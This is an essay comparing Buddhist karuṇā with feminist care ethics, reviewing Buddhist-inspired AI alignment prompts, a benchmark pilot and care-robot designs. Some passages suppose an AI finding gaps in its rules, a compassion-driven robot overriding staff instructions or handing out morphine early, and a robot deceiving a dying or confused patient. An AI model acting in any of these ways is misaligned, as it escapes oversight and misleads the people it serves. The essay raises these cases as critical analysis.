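In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) take up this idea and add three others. They worry mainly about AI that becomes more capable than its overseers. They argue that such a system could find gaps in any set of rules, so its good behavior has to come from how it understands the world. They compare a badly designed AI to a climber so set on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured man.

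Laukkonen and colleagues want to give AI four Buddhist principles. Mindfulness means continuously monitoring one's own reasoning. Emptiness means treating every goal and belief as provisional. Non-duality means seeing no fundamental division between oneself and others. Boundless care means unconditional, impartial concern for the flourishing of all beings. The first three might make a machine harmless without giving it a reason to help anyone, which boundless care is supposed to provide. They also warn of "dumb compassion," which means sacrificing oneself for others without understanding what is causing their distress.

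Laukkonen and colleagues suggest several ways an engineer could build boundless care into a model. One uses a written constitution, a list of principles against which the model criticizes and revises its own answers during training. They would add clauses on relieving suffering, and a second program would check whether each answer considers everyone affected. Another uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for reasoning that equates helping others with helping itself.

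The most ambitious option is to change the architecture. Here they use active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which an agent acts to reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it observes. They write the quantity to minimize as:

F = ∫ q(s, w, u) ln [ q(s, w, u) / ( p(o | s, w, γ) p(s, w | u) p(u) ) ] ds dw du

In this formula, *s* is the state of the machine, *w* is the well-being of others, *u* is a course of action and *o* is the sensor readings. *q* is the machine's current guess about *s*, *w* and *u*, and *p* is its model of how these three relate to each other and produce the readings. F is low when the guess agrees with both the model and the readings. The term γ sets how much weight the machine gives to evidence about other people's well-being. Designers would raise γ for signs of distress, so that a groan changes the robot's plans more than the noise of a trolley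 does.

Raising γ gives distress more weight as evidence, but it doesn't make the machine try to reduce it. For that, the model *p* must predict that people will be well, so that a resident's suffering counts as a failed prediction for the machine to correct. The formula doesn't specify this prediction, so designers would have to add it and face the old question of what being well consists of. Such a machine could also easily avoid failed predictions by leaving the room instead of helping the resident.

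### The experiment with the boundless-care prompt

In what they call a pilot, Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether adding a few paragraphs of text to a user's request improved the answer. They did not build any of these systems, which would be much more complex.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts that invite harmful answers about subjects such as violent crime, self-harm, hate speech and defamation. They ran each request under seven conditions. In the standard condition, the model received only the request. In the boundless-care condition, it also received instructions to make relieving suffering "the foundational criterion for interpreting rules" and to apply those rules flexibly. The instructions included regarding every being's suffering as its "own signal of misalignment" and letting its compassion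 grow with its capabilities. GPT-4o then graded all the answers out of 100.

| Condition | What the added text asked for | Mean score | Effect size against standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | Hold beliefs and goals lightly | 64.7 | 0.33 |
| Prior relaxation | First write down possible biases and harms, then answer | 68.9 | 0.58 |
| Mindfulness | Watch for harmful impulses and correct them | 69.4 | 0.62 |
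| Non-duality | Treat everyone's well-being as interdependent | 71.3 | 0.72 |
| Boundless care | Put the relief of suffering first | 71.6 | 0.77 |
| Combined | All four principles together | 74.7 | 0.96 |

The effect size is the gain divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Laukkonen and colleagues reported an effect size only for the combined prompt. The other figures follow from their means and standard deviations.

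Boundless care did best of the single principles, but it beat non-duality by less than half a point. The combined prompt scored three points higher than boundless care. The researchers' statistical test did not distinguish emptiness from the standard condition, although they were more than five points apart. With equal numbers of answers in each condition, a gap of three points can't be significant either. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the other principles add anything to boundless care.

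A bigger problem is that the researchers asked the model for compassion and then gave it marks for sounding compassionate. Depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance made up 40 percent of the marks, while harmfulness, clarity of refusal, bias and acknowledgment of uncertainty made up the other 60 percent. If the overall score follows these weights, a rise of about 30 points on the first three criteria would produce the whole 12-point gain from boundless care, even if the answers were no safer.

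Some answers were probably safer. For example, when asked for the easiest way to impugn someone's moral character, GPT-4o with no added text explained how to do it, with a caution. With the combined prompt, it proposed a different approach and talked about understanding and mutual respect.

Even if the whole gain were real, it would be hard to credit Buddhism for it. The standard condition had no added text, so nobody knows how well the model would have done with an ordinary instruction of the same length, such as to be kind and think about who might get hurt. Such instructions are easy to write. For example, Phelps and Russell (2025) studied how GPT-3.5 acts on plain prompts for altruism and selfishness in economic games in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*.

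A prompting experiment can show that a model applies a principle in its writing when the prompt states it, but not that the model would keep to the principle through a long night shift, when a user argues against it, or once it is removed from the prompt. The benchmark also leaves out the hard cases in care. For most harmful requests, the compassionate and cautious answers are roughly the same, but they may differ when a resident in severe pain begs a robot for her next dose of morphine two hours early. The rule about timing exists to protect her, and a robot that puts relief first and treats rules flexibly may well give her the dose.

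### Compassion without judgment

A later version of the paper added a test of cooperation, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get three points each, and if both defect, they get one each. If only one defects, that player gets five and the other gets nothing. According to Shimo's *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, the paper reported an effect size above 7, which is very large.

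Shimo, a software developer, tried to repeat the result on three smaller models, using a new prompt based on the same four principles. Each model played 20 rounds against each of six fixed strategies. Qwen 2.5, the smallest model, cooperated in 52.5 percent of rounds without the prompt and 99.2 percent with it. With the prompt, it cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected, and lost by 96 points to 1. Its total score against all six opponents fell from 285 to 271.

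Shimo calls this "blind compassion," and a care robot could easily show something similar. If one resident rings forty times a night, a robot that answers every call as though it were the first will spend the night in her room while other residents wait.

The prompt had less effect on the other two models. Cooperation rose from 61.7 to 70 percent in Qwen 3.5 and from 75 to 87.5 percent in GPT-4o-mini. Shimo concludes that smarter models resist ethical instructions. However, results in Shimo's own code repository, *contemplative agent rules*, suggest that the prompt's wording matters at least as much as the model's intelligence. There, Shimo's prompt raised cooperation in Qwen 3.5 from 62.5 to 68.3 percent, while the original paper's prompt raised it to 91.7 percent. Shimo ran each model only once per condition in the published comparison, so none of these numbers is very reliable.

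### Training instead of prompting

Laukkonen and colleagues hope to move from prompts to training, and two experiments unrelated to Buddhism give some idea of what to expect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a model trained on documents about animal welfare that never mentioned humans. It scored 55.7 percent on ANIMA, a test of compassion, against 44.8 percent for a model trained on documents about urban density. It also became more compassionate toward people, and this survived later training in following instructions. Karuṇā is likewise supposed to be a general response to suffering, whoever is suffering.

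The second experiment, reported in *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), is less encouraging. A model that had already learned compassion toward animals scored 60.2 percent on the 30 English questions of a version of ANIMA. Further training on examples of helpful answers lowered the score to 35.7 percent, while training on computer code instead left it about the same, at 65.2 percent. Any company selling a care robot will want it to be helpful, so it would have to test for compassion again at the end of training. Both experiments measured what models write about suffering, and neither tested how a robot would treat someone it was washing.

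### A care robot modeled on Guanyin

Miao, a humanities scholar at Southeast University in Nanjing, comes closer to describing an actual care robot. Miao models it on Guanyin, the bodhisattva who hears the cries of suffering beings and helps them, and whom worshippers often picture as a compassionate mother. The idea of a moral exemplar comes from the philosopher Martin Gibert, in whose approach designers assemble a group of virtuous people, collect morally relevant data and build a decision algorithm from it.

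Guanyin is an awkward choice for this method because there is no data to learn from. In the stories, Guanyin rescues people from every kind of danger and grants children to the childless, but an engineer can't learn from them how hard to grip a frail arm. The data would have to come from nurses whom patients and colleagues consider compassionate, though Guanyin's example might help in choosing those nurses.

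Miao bases the robot's directives on the four immeasurables. Loving-kindness is a standing instruction, so the robot doesn't need to simulate an emotion. It treats a resident who insults it as well as one who thanks it, because its conduct must not depend on who the person is, their mood or whether they respond. Compassion means engaging with distress. Many machines treat an upset user as an exception and stop, but this one would treat distress as part of its ordinary work. Sympathetic joy means noticing when things go well, such as when a resident walks to the dining room for the first time since her fall. Without this, Miao argues, the robot would only look for what is wrong with people.

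Equanimity is the hardest of the four to apply to a robot. In a human carer it prevents favoritism and burnout. A robot doesn't burn out or naturally dislike someone who hits it, but it can still treat people unequally if its training data covers some of them better than others, a risk Miao acknowledges. For an engineer, equanimity would mostly mean checking that the robot works equally well for everyone.

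The central component is a "compassion-driven ethical governor," software that checks what the robot is about to do. It uses the robot's sensors to look for signs of distress, confusion or unmet need in people nearby. If it finds any, it can change the planned action, put relieving the distress ahead of the task or call for help. Miao holds that consistently helpful behavior is enough, whether or not the robot feels anything.

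Suppose this robot is washing the man who has had a stroke, and he pulls his arm away. The governor detects distress. The robot could slow down, warm the water, stop or fetch a nurse, and Miao gives no rule for choosing. If the robot always gives way to distress, the man will never get washed and will eventually develop sores. Śāntideva would accept a small pain now to prevent a greater one later. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly call for benevolent goals at many time scales, since some suffering is a necessary part of something good, such as raising a child. Miao does want the robot to follow a resident's emotional state over the long term, but the robot would need some way to let that record outweigh a flinch.

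The governor also depends on reading people correctly. The robot would analyze faces, voices and body language, and Miao concedes that it might overlook or misjudge elderly people who are reserved about their feelings. This would undermine equanimity in particular, because a man used to hiding pain would get less attention than a more expressive neighbor, even though the robot had no preference between them. A button would help people who are willing to press it, but a nurse would still have to check on the others.

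Nobody has built or tested the governor. Miao lists the shortage of empirical studies as a limitation and asks philosophers and engineers to develop the idea together. Most of the existing robots Miao discusses were designed with other aims. For example, Miao says HAL embodies the Buddhist value of protecting life because it reads the wearer's muscle signals and supports their movements. (Miao describes the old person wearing the suit, whereas van Wynsberghe described the nurse wearing it.) The example shows that a Buddhist can approve of HAL, but it gives an engineer no reason to build it differently.

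Miao also attributes the emotional side of Japanese care robots to Buddhist culture and the practicality of American ones to individualism. HAL fits this pattern poorly, since it is Japanese but very practical.

Miao treats dependence as the most serious risk. An old person who believes a robot is compassionate will tend to trust its decisions and may see less of other people. A company could also exploit this trust to sell the person products. The directives make the problem worse, because the better the robot follows them, the more convincing it becomes. Miao therefore proposes that care robots should assist human carers and never replace them, but a care home that is short of nurses may not follow this rule.

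### Precepts for a temple robot

In 2026, a robot named Gabi received its own version of the five precepts at Jogyesa Temple in Seoul. Lay Buddhists traditionally undertake not to kill, steal, engage in sexual misconduct, lie or take intoxicants. Gabi's precepts include a ban on deception, adapted from the precept against lying. They also include a duty to obey humans, which has no counterpart among the traditional five and looks more like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics than anything in Buddhism.

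Precepts are easier to program than a vow to save all beings, because most of them are prohibitions. They also require much less. A robot that is switched off breaks none of the traditional five, but nobody would call it compassionate. For a human Buddhist, keeping the precepts is a form of training that supports the four immeasurables. Gabi's rules would give a care robot no reason to bring someone a glass of water unless they were combined with something like Miao's governor.

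Obedience can also conflict with compassion. If a manager tells the robot to skip its evening round and clean the corridor, an obedient robot will do so even if a resident is lying on her bedroom floor. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe recognized that a lifting robot can't obey every order from a patient. Still, there is good reason to want obedience from a machine whose judgment nobody has tested, because a robot that overrides its instructions whenever it detects suffering will also override them on every false alarm. A sensible designer might let the robot interrupt a task to call a person, but not decide alone that the order was wrong.

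Not everyone accepts the ban on deception. Miao considers terminally ill patients whose condition others are asked to hide from them, and praises Buddhist compassion because, unlike a strict rule of honesty, it lets a robot adjust what it says to the patient's state of mind. The idea of skillful means gives this some support. In a parable from the *Lotus Sutra*, a father gets his children out of a burning house by promising them toy carts, then gives them something better, and the text denies that he lied. A robot has a weaker claim to this freedom than the father, who knew his children and could see the fire. A robot that tells a dying woman she looks well may have completely misread her, and she will have less reason to believe it when it later reassures her truthfully.

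A strict ban would also affect how the robot talks. Miao wants it to use gentle language and a soothing tone when someone is sad, to simulate compassionate behavior. A soothing tone doesn't deceive anyone who knows the speaker is a machine, but telling a resident with dementia "I was worried about you" probably does deceive her. The robot could instead tell her that it has noticed she is upset and has asked someone to come, which would be kind without breaking the precept.

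### Are Buddhist robots a good idea at all?

Other Buddhist philosophers doubt that compassion should be a separate addition to a machine. Soraj Hongladarom, a Thai philosopher, argues in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) that technical and ethical excellence belong together, and he calls the ideal of a machine with both "machine enlightenment". On this view, a lifting robot that moves patients quickly but frightens them is a bad lifting robot, and adding a governor afterward would be a sign that the engineers had done only half their job. Hongladarom's ideal is as distant as the bodhisattva vow, but a hospital could already use it as a reason not to buy such a robot.

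Peter Hershock, in *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), is more concerned with what happens to people. Miao draws on Hershock's relational view of existence to argue that AI is more than a tool, but Hershock uses it mainly to warn that people who hand over attention and effort to intelligent machines lose practice in both. He wants them to cultivate those capacities instead. A robot that detected every sign of distress on a ward might slowly make the nurses worse at noticing it. Hershock's approach gives a designer less to build than Miao's. It mostly suggests leaving some of the noticing to the staff, even where a sensor would be quicker.

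The anthropologists Hannah Gould and Holly Walters raise a more basic objection in *Bad Buddhists, Good Robots* (2020). They call Buddhist robot projects "techno-salvationist," meaning that the designers look to technology for a kind of salvation and expect good robots to make up for the failings of human Buddhists. If people have become less compassionate, or no one has time to visit the old, a machine that performs compassion does not address the cause and may make it easier to tolerate.

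This objection applies directly to some of Miao's claims. Miao hopes that contact with a compassionate robot will inspire people to reflect on their moral shortcomings and follow the example of the bodhisattvas, but there is little reason to expect a machine that lifts people out of the bath to have this effect.

The best reply to Gould and Walters is a more modest claim, that a robot can relieve some duḥkha (suffering) even if it doesn't save or improve anybody. A Buddhist can welcome a robot that brings water to a thirsty man at night for that reason alone. Miao makes a similar argument about temples, where robots could take over routine administration and leave the monks more time for study and meditation. The benefit depends on what people do with the time saved. If a care home uses the robot to cut its night staff, Gould and Walters's criticism applies to that home.

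Commercial incentives make this worse. Miao advises companies to make compassionate AI part of their brand identity. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that this risks "carewashing," and they suggest independent certification, like organic food labels. To certify a care robot, an inspector could measure whether residents were in less pain and less afraid than before it arrived, and check how many night staff remained, even though the inspector could not observe karuṇā in the robot itself.

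## How far is karuṇā the same thing as care?

Karuṇā and care are alike, but less so than the shared word "care" suggests. Laukkonen and colleagues call one of their four principles "boundless care," Garfield translates karuṇā as "care," and scholars who compare the traditions mostly stress how much they share. If the two meant the same thing, an engineer could take requirements from van Wynsberghe and goals from the bodhisattva vow and expect them to fit together.

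### The case for likeness

Garfield chose "care" over "compassion" because he thinks it better conveys a readiness to act, as in "caregiving" and "caring for". "Compassion" comes from Latin words for undergoing or suffering something together with someone, which describes what happens to a person rather than what she does. A visitor who cries at the bedside of the man who has had a stroke feels compassion in the Latin sense. On Garfield's account, she doesn't have karuṇā unless she is also prepared to do something for him.

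In *Toward a Buddhist Ecological Ethic of Care*, Simonds (2023) bases his comparison of Tibetan Buddhist ethics and care ethics on this translation. Like Garfield, he treats Tibetan Buddhist ethics as a training of perception. He finds three parallels with care ethics.

One point of comparison is spontaneity. A Tibetan practitioner meditates on interdependence until she sees the world that way by habit, and compassionate action is supposed to follow without her consulting a rule. Simonds compares this with the ecofeminist Marti Kheel, who complained that universal rules ignore the spontaneous and emotional part of each situation. Bai opens *Decentering the Ego-self and Releasing the Care-consciousness* with a Zen exchange that illustrates this spontaneity. A monk asks what the Bodhisattva of Great Compassion does with so many hands and eyes, and his companion answers that it is like someone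 reaching back for a pillow in the middle of the night.

Another parallel is interdependence. Simonds compares the Buddhist doctrine with the philosopher Lori Gruen's "entangled empathy," an attentive kind of caring that starts from the fact that our relationships with people and animals shape who we are. The last parallel is active concern for others, where Simonds says karuṇā mirrors feminist care "in a nearly identical way."

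His main evidence is a story about the Indian Buddhist master Asaṅga, who wanted to meet the bodhisattva Maitreya. Asaṅga meditated on compassion in seclusion for twelve years, but Maitreya never appeared. He gave up, and on his return he came across a starving dog covered in maggots. He had nothing to feed it, so he cut a piece of flesh from his own leg. He saw that pulling the maggots from its wounds might save the dog but would kill the maggots, so he decided to coax them out with his tongue. He shut his eyes, bent down and found himself licking the dust by the side of the road. The dog had gone, and Maitreya was standing in its place.

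Simonds concludes that someone who only meditates on compassion hasn't fully developed it, and Asaṅga's story supports him well. Asaṅga also does several things Tronto would ask of him. He notices the dog, takes responsibility for its hunger, and adapts his treatment to both the dog and the maggots, which few others would have thought to care for.

But the dog vanishes before anyone can see how it responds to the treatment, so on Tronto's account the care is unfinished. The story is about what happens to Asaṅga, who is rewarded as soon as he bends down. A nurse who judged her work this way could leave the ward satisfied because she had tried.

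Simonds also uses the story to answer the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who objected that compassion registers a creature's undeserved suffering without asking who is to blame for it. Josephine Donovan and Carol Adams, who apply care ethics to animals, reply that caring includes finding out who is doing the harm and stopping it. Simonds says this is precisely what Asaṅga did, but that is a stretch. Asaṅga never asks who let the dog starve, and he tries to save the maggots, the only creatures he can see harming it. Donovan and Adams's interest in blame comes from feminist politics. A Buddhist who traces suffering to confusion, attraction and aversion has less reason to look for someone to blame.

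### A mother's care

Deane Curtin and John Powers compared Buddhist and feminist uses of mothering in 1994. Orr's *In A Mindful Moral Voice* (2014) argues that karuṇā and Gilligan's ethic of care both grow out of the care a mother gives her child, without which no child would live to become a moral adult. On this view, karuṇā is an ordinary human capacity that teachers can develop in boys as well as girls. But Orr notes that people in the modern West have tended to confine women's care to the family, whereas karuṇā extends to everyone.

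According to the Discourse on Lovingkindness, as translated in Lion's Roar's *Motherhood Is More Than a Metaphor*, people should cherish all living beings "with a boundless heart," as a mother protects her only child with her life. In other Buddhist teachings, the meditator is in the child's position, because over countless rebirths every being has at some time been the meditator's mother and cared for them.

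The reversed version is close to Noddings's account of care. *Comparison of Buddhist and Contemporary Care Ethics* (Shih, 2025) explains that Noddings distinguishes natural caring, in which "I must" and "I want" coincide, from ethical caring, which people need when natural caring runs out. A tired nurse who feels nothing for the man in the bed can recall the best moments when she cared for someone or someone cared for her, and let the memory move her. The Tibetan meditator also draws on having received care, but while the nurse remembers something that happened to her, he has to take it on trust that most of the beings he regards as his mothers once cared for him.

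Jacoby, in *Tibetan Buddhist Metaphors and Models of Motherhood*, finds a "deeply gendered chasm" between the ideal of loving all beings as one's mothers and the work of raising children. Male renunciates have most often embodied the ideal, which they can do without ever looking after a child. The women who raise children focus their affection intensely on particular people.

The metaphor also shows that karuṇā covers less than care does. The fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa compared the four immeasurables to a mother's love for four sons. Loving-kindness is like her love for the baby, compassion (karuṇā) like her love for the sick boy, sympathetic joy for the adolescent and equanimity for the grown man. Karuṇā is therefore what she feels when something is wrong, and much of what she does, such as feeding a healthy baby, expresses one of the other three. Fisher and Tronto's definition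 of care includes maintaining the world as well as repairing it, so all four immeasurables together would be a better match for care.

### Relational self and non-self

Care ethicists and Buddhists both reject the idea that people are self-sufficient individuals who enter relationships by choice. Care ethicists think relationships make people who they are. Orr draws on Nancy Chodorow, who argued that girls stay closely attached to their mothers for longer than boys do, and so grow up experiencing themselves as continuous with others. Buddhists deny that any independent self exists, which seems to imply that neither the daughter nor the mother exists.

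Makransky (2022) explains in *The Buddhist Critique* that emptiness means our thoughts of self and other are limited constructs, which never fully define anyone. He warns against taking it to mean that we don't exist. Orr makes a similar point about Nāgārjuna, the Indian philosopher who did most to develop the idea. Nāgārjuna accepted everyday uses of "I" and "mine" and objected only to treating such words as names for something permanent and independent. On both readings, the man in the bed still exists and can have a sore shoulder.

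On this reading, non-self is quite close to the relational self. Orr adds an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that a child learns the word "pain" from adults who respond when he cries. He learns the language for even his most private experience from other people. Others have made similar connections. Hu (2008), in *Participatory Peacemaking*, uses feminist theory to help develop a Buddhist social ethics, and Peetush (2018), in *The Ethics of Interconnectedness*, sees parallels between non-self and the philosopher Charles Taylor's account of the self.

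Care ethics and Buddhism still differ in practice over how much a carer should identify with her role. Suppose the patient's daughter visits him every evening. To a care ethicist, being his daughter is part of who she is and a good reason to come. A Buddhist would also want her to come, but would see "I am his daughter" as a thought she can cling to, and one that will hurt her if he stops recognizing her. A care ethicist would probably accept her grief as part of a relationship worth having, while a Buddhist would want to help her cling less to being his daughter.

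Dalmiya's *Particularizing the moral self* (2001) is a "feminist Buddhist exchange" about the moral self that also concerns how people deliberate and reach moral decisions. Her later book, *Caring to Know* (2016), argues that experiences of caring and being cared for can help people find out what is true, according to Kirloskar-Steinbach's review of the same title. It therefore matters whether a weaker sense of self helps or hinders a carer in understanding another person.

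### Does compassion need a separate self?

Blum (2018), in *One-to-One Fellow-Feeling, Universal Identification and Oneness, and Group Solidarities*, thinks a carer needs a clear sense that she and the person she cares for are separate people. He takes the point from Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher, who held that a person with real fellow-feeling feels the other's sorrow as the other's. Besides knowing that the two of them are physically separate, she has to stay aware that the other's temperament and wishes may be quite different from her own.

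Blum describes two ways to go wrong without this awareness. A carer may be concerned about someone only because she sees herself in him, which is a form of self-love. Or she may mistake her own wishes for his. For example, a nurse who hates to be seen crying might leave the stroke patient alone behind the curtain when he wants company.

Feminists noticed that society often teaches women to subordinate themselves to the men in their lives, so a woman may care for a man partly because she thinks his needs matter more than hers. By contrast, Gilligan's most mature moral reasoners include themselves among the people they care for. Dunne and Manheim (2022) write in *Compassion, Self-compassion, and Skill in Means* that Indo-Tibetan Buddhists center compassion on others rather than oneself.

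Blum finds no sign of these worries in the Dalai Lama's *An Open Heart* or in Garfield's *Engaging Buddhism*, and suggests a reason. If suffering pervades every life, compassion is appropriate toward anyone at any time. A compassionate person responds to each being as a sufferer, and so has less need to know that being as an individual.

Blum's charge of self-love applies to some Buddhists more than others. In *Healing Ecology*, Loy (2010) takes non-self to mean that we are not separate from other people or the natural world. Orr quotes him comparing care for the rainforests to care for his own leg. People look after their legs out of self-interest, so the comparison is open to Blum's objection. Śāntideva's argument avoids the objection because he holds that suffering belongs to nobody.

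Blum's other worry, about misreading people, is more serious, but Buddhists have more to say about it than he allows. A carer who projects her own wishes onto a patient shows the kind of confusion and attachment that Buddhists meditate to weaken. Blum notes that Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, thought our fantasies about people constantly keep us from seeing what they need, and that she drew on Buddhism in her later work. Skillful means also requires knowing the individual, since a carer can't fit her words to a patient if she knows only that he suffers.

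In a footnote, Blum grants that the Dalai Lama's compassion might be a readiness to respond to people as individuals, though he doesn't get that impression from the Dalai Lama's writings. He is probably right about their emphasis. A meditator can practice compassion for all beings without learning anything about any of them, whereas Noddings's engrossment requires attending to a particular person.

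### Learning to care

Buddhists and care ethicists also seem to learn compassion in different ways, the former through meditation and the latter through hands-on care. Simonds favors a Tibetan sequence of view, meditation and action. A student first understands interdependence, then meditates on it until it shapes her ordinary experience, and then acts from that experience. Other scholars of Buddhism recommend reflecting on aphorisms or, in Garfield's case, on moral stories.

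In an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Academy of Religion, a scholar makes a good argument for this kind of training. The scholar argues that theories of solidarity have a gap if they rest only on the fact that people depend on one another, and that Buddhists can fill it by training people to realize that fact for themselves. Care ethicists have reason to take this seriously. Hospital managers, for example, know that they depend on their cleaners, but this doesn't always affect how they treat them.

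Tronto also objects that people who treat care as a disposition "still center on the caring subject" and neglect the relationship. But she doesn't think care is simply innate, and says people can and must train their attentiveness to needs.

Secular Buddhist Network's *A mindfulness based feminist ethics of care* (2024) applies her objection to Stephen Batchelor, who teaches a secular form of Buddhism centered on care. Batchelor's list of thirty-two skills and virtues omits responsiveness. The word he translates as "care" is *appamāda*, which other translators often render as "heedfulness." The Buddha compared *appamāda* to an elephant's footprint, which is big enough to contain the footprint of every other creature. Buddhist scholars have translated two different words as "care," so the English word alone is weak evidence that Buddhists and feminists mean the same thing.

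The contrast between developing compassion through meditation and learning care at the bedside is easy to exaggerate. Batchelor himself says that people learn care by living with others who embody it, and the Secular Buddhist Network essay recommends mindfulness to support the attentiveness that care ethicists want. Even after years of meditation, Asaṅga needed an encounter with a suffering dog to awaken his compassion. A nurse could meditate before her shift to become calmer, and later ask the patient whether the wash was any better.

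### Two deathbeds

Shih, a Buddhist monastic who teaches in Taiwan and has long worked as a hospital chaplain, compares the traditions to develop a Buddhist theory of spiritual care for the dying. According to Shih, both traditions describe people as living in a web of relationships, extend care outward from those who are closest, and adjust their goals as circumstances change.

Shih also finds three differences, the first of which is in their origins. Care ethicists developed their theory in opposition to theories of justice and equality, and critics have accused them of favoritism ever since. Buddhists, however, derive both compassion and equality from the doctrine of dependent origination. Shih concedes that this difference matters less in practice, because most Buddhists are ordinary people who also care more for those close to them.

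The second difference is what moves the carer. When natural caring fails, Noddings has the carer rely on memory, whereas Buddhists rely on a deepening understanding. They begin by reasoning from their own case that others, too, would not like to be killed. Later they see that nobody is permanently close or distant, since closeness depends on changing conditions. Finally they regard the carer, the person cared for and the help itself as equally empty.

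The starting point is very close to what Noddings rejects as putting oneself in the other's shoes. It works well for killing, since almost everyone would object to being killed, but less well for deciding whether a patient wants the nurse to chat. Blum's warning about mistaking one's own wishes for someone else's applies there.

The third difference is how far care extends. Noddings describes encounters between living people and looks for no ultimate reality behind them, while Buddhist care also covers the lives after this one. This difference matters a great deal in Shih's two cases.

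Xiaojun, a devout Buddhist of nearly fifty, was dying of cervical cancer. She had come to the hospice ward for pain control, but she planned to return to treatment and had set her hopes on her temple's healing ceremony. She was too ill to go. Her sister couldn't accept how drowsy she had become and removed her morphine patch. Xiaojun also resisted painkillers, because she wanted to stay awake for the ceremony's devotions. The staff wondered whether anyone had told her the truth about her illness, and found from her records that a doctor had.

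The chaplain told Xiaojun firmly that no ceremony could cure a disease at this stage. If it could, the former head of her own community would not have fallen ill and died while it still needed him. Xiaojun should instead prepare for her next life and rely on Guanyin to guide her. Xiaojun was badly shaken and then fell asleep. The chaplain had to leave the hospital that day and asked a friend to speak lovingly to Xiaojun when she woke.

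By the next visit Xiaojun was close to death. The chaplain hung a picture of Guanyin where she could see it, and she kept her eyes on it until she died, while her family and friends chanted. The friend said afterward that Xiaojun had been less afraid since the conversation.

Shih analyzes the case using a traditional list, the Four Means of Embracing. Beneficial action sets the goal, which here is to lessen fear of death. Giving means concrete help, including teaching and reassurance. Kind speech covers tone and gesture as well as words, and Shih allows it to be stern when a patient is hiding behind a false hope. Shih takes the fourth, usually translated as "working together," to mean choosing a method that suits the patient, such as the picture of her own bodhisattva.

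A care ethicist would recognize much of this as good care. The care extended to the sister, who was so distressed that she had hit a nurse. The chaplain took her to the shrine room to calm down, and their brother promised that she could live with him. The stern conversation is more debatable. Shih describes spiritual care as finding out what the suffering is, what causes it and how to end it, which resembles the diagnosis that Noddings contrasts with engrossment. There is also little evidence that the conversation helped, only a friend's account and the fact that Xiaojun, who was very ill, fell asleep. But her hope was leading her to refuse pain relief, and she had little time left for a gentler approach.

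The second patient was Meiyun, a widow in her fifties who had poisoned herself and bitterly regretted it. She was fully conscious and frightened, and she knew she would die within days. She agreed to see the chaplain. The chaplain told her that life is more than this one lifetime, and taught her to repent and make vows for the lives to come. The chaplain also led her through the ceremony of taking refuge in the Buddha, his teaching and his community. She died the next day.

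A care ethicist could support the ceremony because it met Meiyun's need for forgiveness and company. Shih also sees a benefit for her future lives, which neither Meiyun nor anyone else at the bedside could confirm. The two views recommend the same thing when the patient is willing. But if a patient doesn't believe in rebirth, a chaplain concerned about the patient's next life may be tempted to keep talking when Tronto would want the chaplain to stop.

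In *Are Freedom from Suffering and Boundless Compassion Contradictory Ideals?*, Panaïoti (2014) examines whether Buddhists can consistently hold both ideals. A chaplain whose heart aches for Meiyun isn't free of suffering, but someone may doubt the compassion of a chaplain whose heart doesn't ache. Garfield's translation suggests a solution, since a person can be committed to helping without being in pain. Care ethicists hardly face the problem, because they don't ask carers to be free of sorrow.

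### Can compassion join care and justice?

Shih wants to combine care with equality, but finds that Noddings's attempt to do so, "care-driven justice", still lacks a clear definition. Vanden Eynde (2004), in *Reflection on Martha Nussbaum's Work on Compassion from a Buddhist Perspective*, had already tried to join care and justice through compassion. She argues that their defenders disagree because they imagine the self differently. Defenders of justice imagine an autonomous self with rights, while defenders of care imagine one that is contingent, feeling and thinking. Vanden Eynde proposes an extended self-image with traits of both. She thinks Nussbaum's concept of compassion can bridge the two sides, and looks to Buddhist philosophy for further help.

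Garfield argues, as Orr reports, that a theory of rights doesn't give anyone a reason to adhere to it. Compassion gives people that reason and can move them to set up a system of rights in the first place. Orr adds that compassion can't regulate public life by itself, because most people are far from enlightened and pursue their own interests. On a ward, compassion explains why the stroke patient should have a right to refuse a wash, and the right protects him when the nurse has no compassion left.

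This division of labor is sensible, but it joins care and justice only in motive, so a nurse with seven patients and one hour still has to decide who waits. Looking to Buddhism for a better self-image is also a little odd, since Buddhists want people not to cling to any self-image.

### Which parallels survive

Simonds's claim that karuṇā and care are "nearly identical" depends partly on which writers he compares. His Buddhist sources are Tibetan, and he reads them through Garfield, who had already translated karuṇā as "care". The care ethicists he uses are mostly ecofeminists such as Kheel and Gruen. Tronto's account of care as work with several phases would have been a harder test of the claim.

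The parallel about action passes even that test. In both traditions, someone who sees the stroke patient's fear should do something about it, and warm feelings are no substitute. The parallel about spontaneity is weaker. In both, the nurse should respond to this man on this morning, but Tronto would add that good care also takes planning, staff and warm water, which an act as spontaneous as reaching for a pillow in the dark can't provide. Both traditions also hold that nobody is self-sufficient, though they differ on how tightly people should hold on to the relationships they depend on. A mother's love serves in both as a model of how strongly to care, but it is a poor guide to how many people one can care for in that way.

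Karuṇā still differs from care. A Buddhist can have karuṇā for a sick man on another continent, and may be ready to help him if the chance comes, but Tronto would say that nobody has cared for him yet.

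## May a carer put some people before others?

Most people think a daughter may visit her own father in a care home before she visits the man in the next room. Care ethicists can explain why, but Buddhists who cultivate equal concern for all beings seem to have more trouble doing so. Nurses have to put some patients before others many times a shift, because several need them at once.

### The case for special ties

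In her early work, Noddings distinguished caring-for, which is hands-on care, from caring-about, which is having caring ideas or intentions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she pictured obligation spreading outward from the carer in circles. The carer knows those closest to her well enough to judge what each of them needs, but knows less about people farther out. Noddings doubted that anybody could care for everyone. She held that people must care for the humans and animals near them, to the extent that these are in need and able to respond, and that they owe less to distant strangers if there is no hope that the care will be completed.

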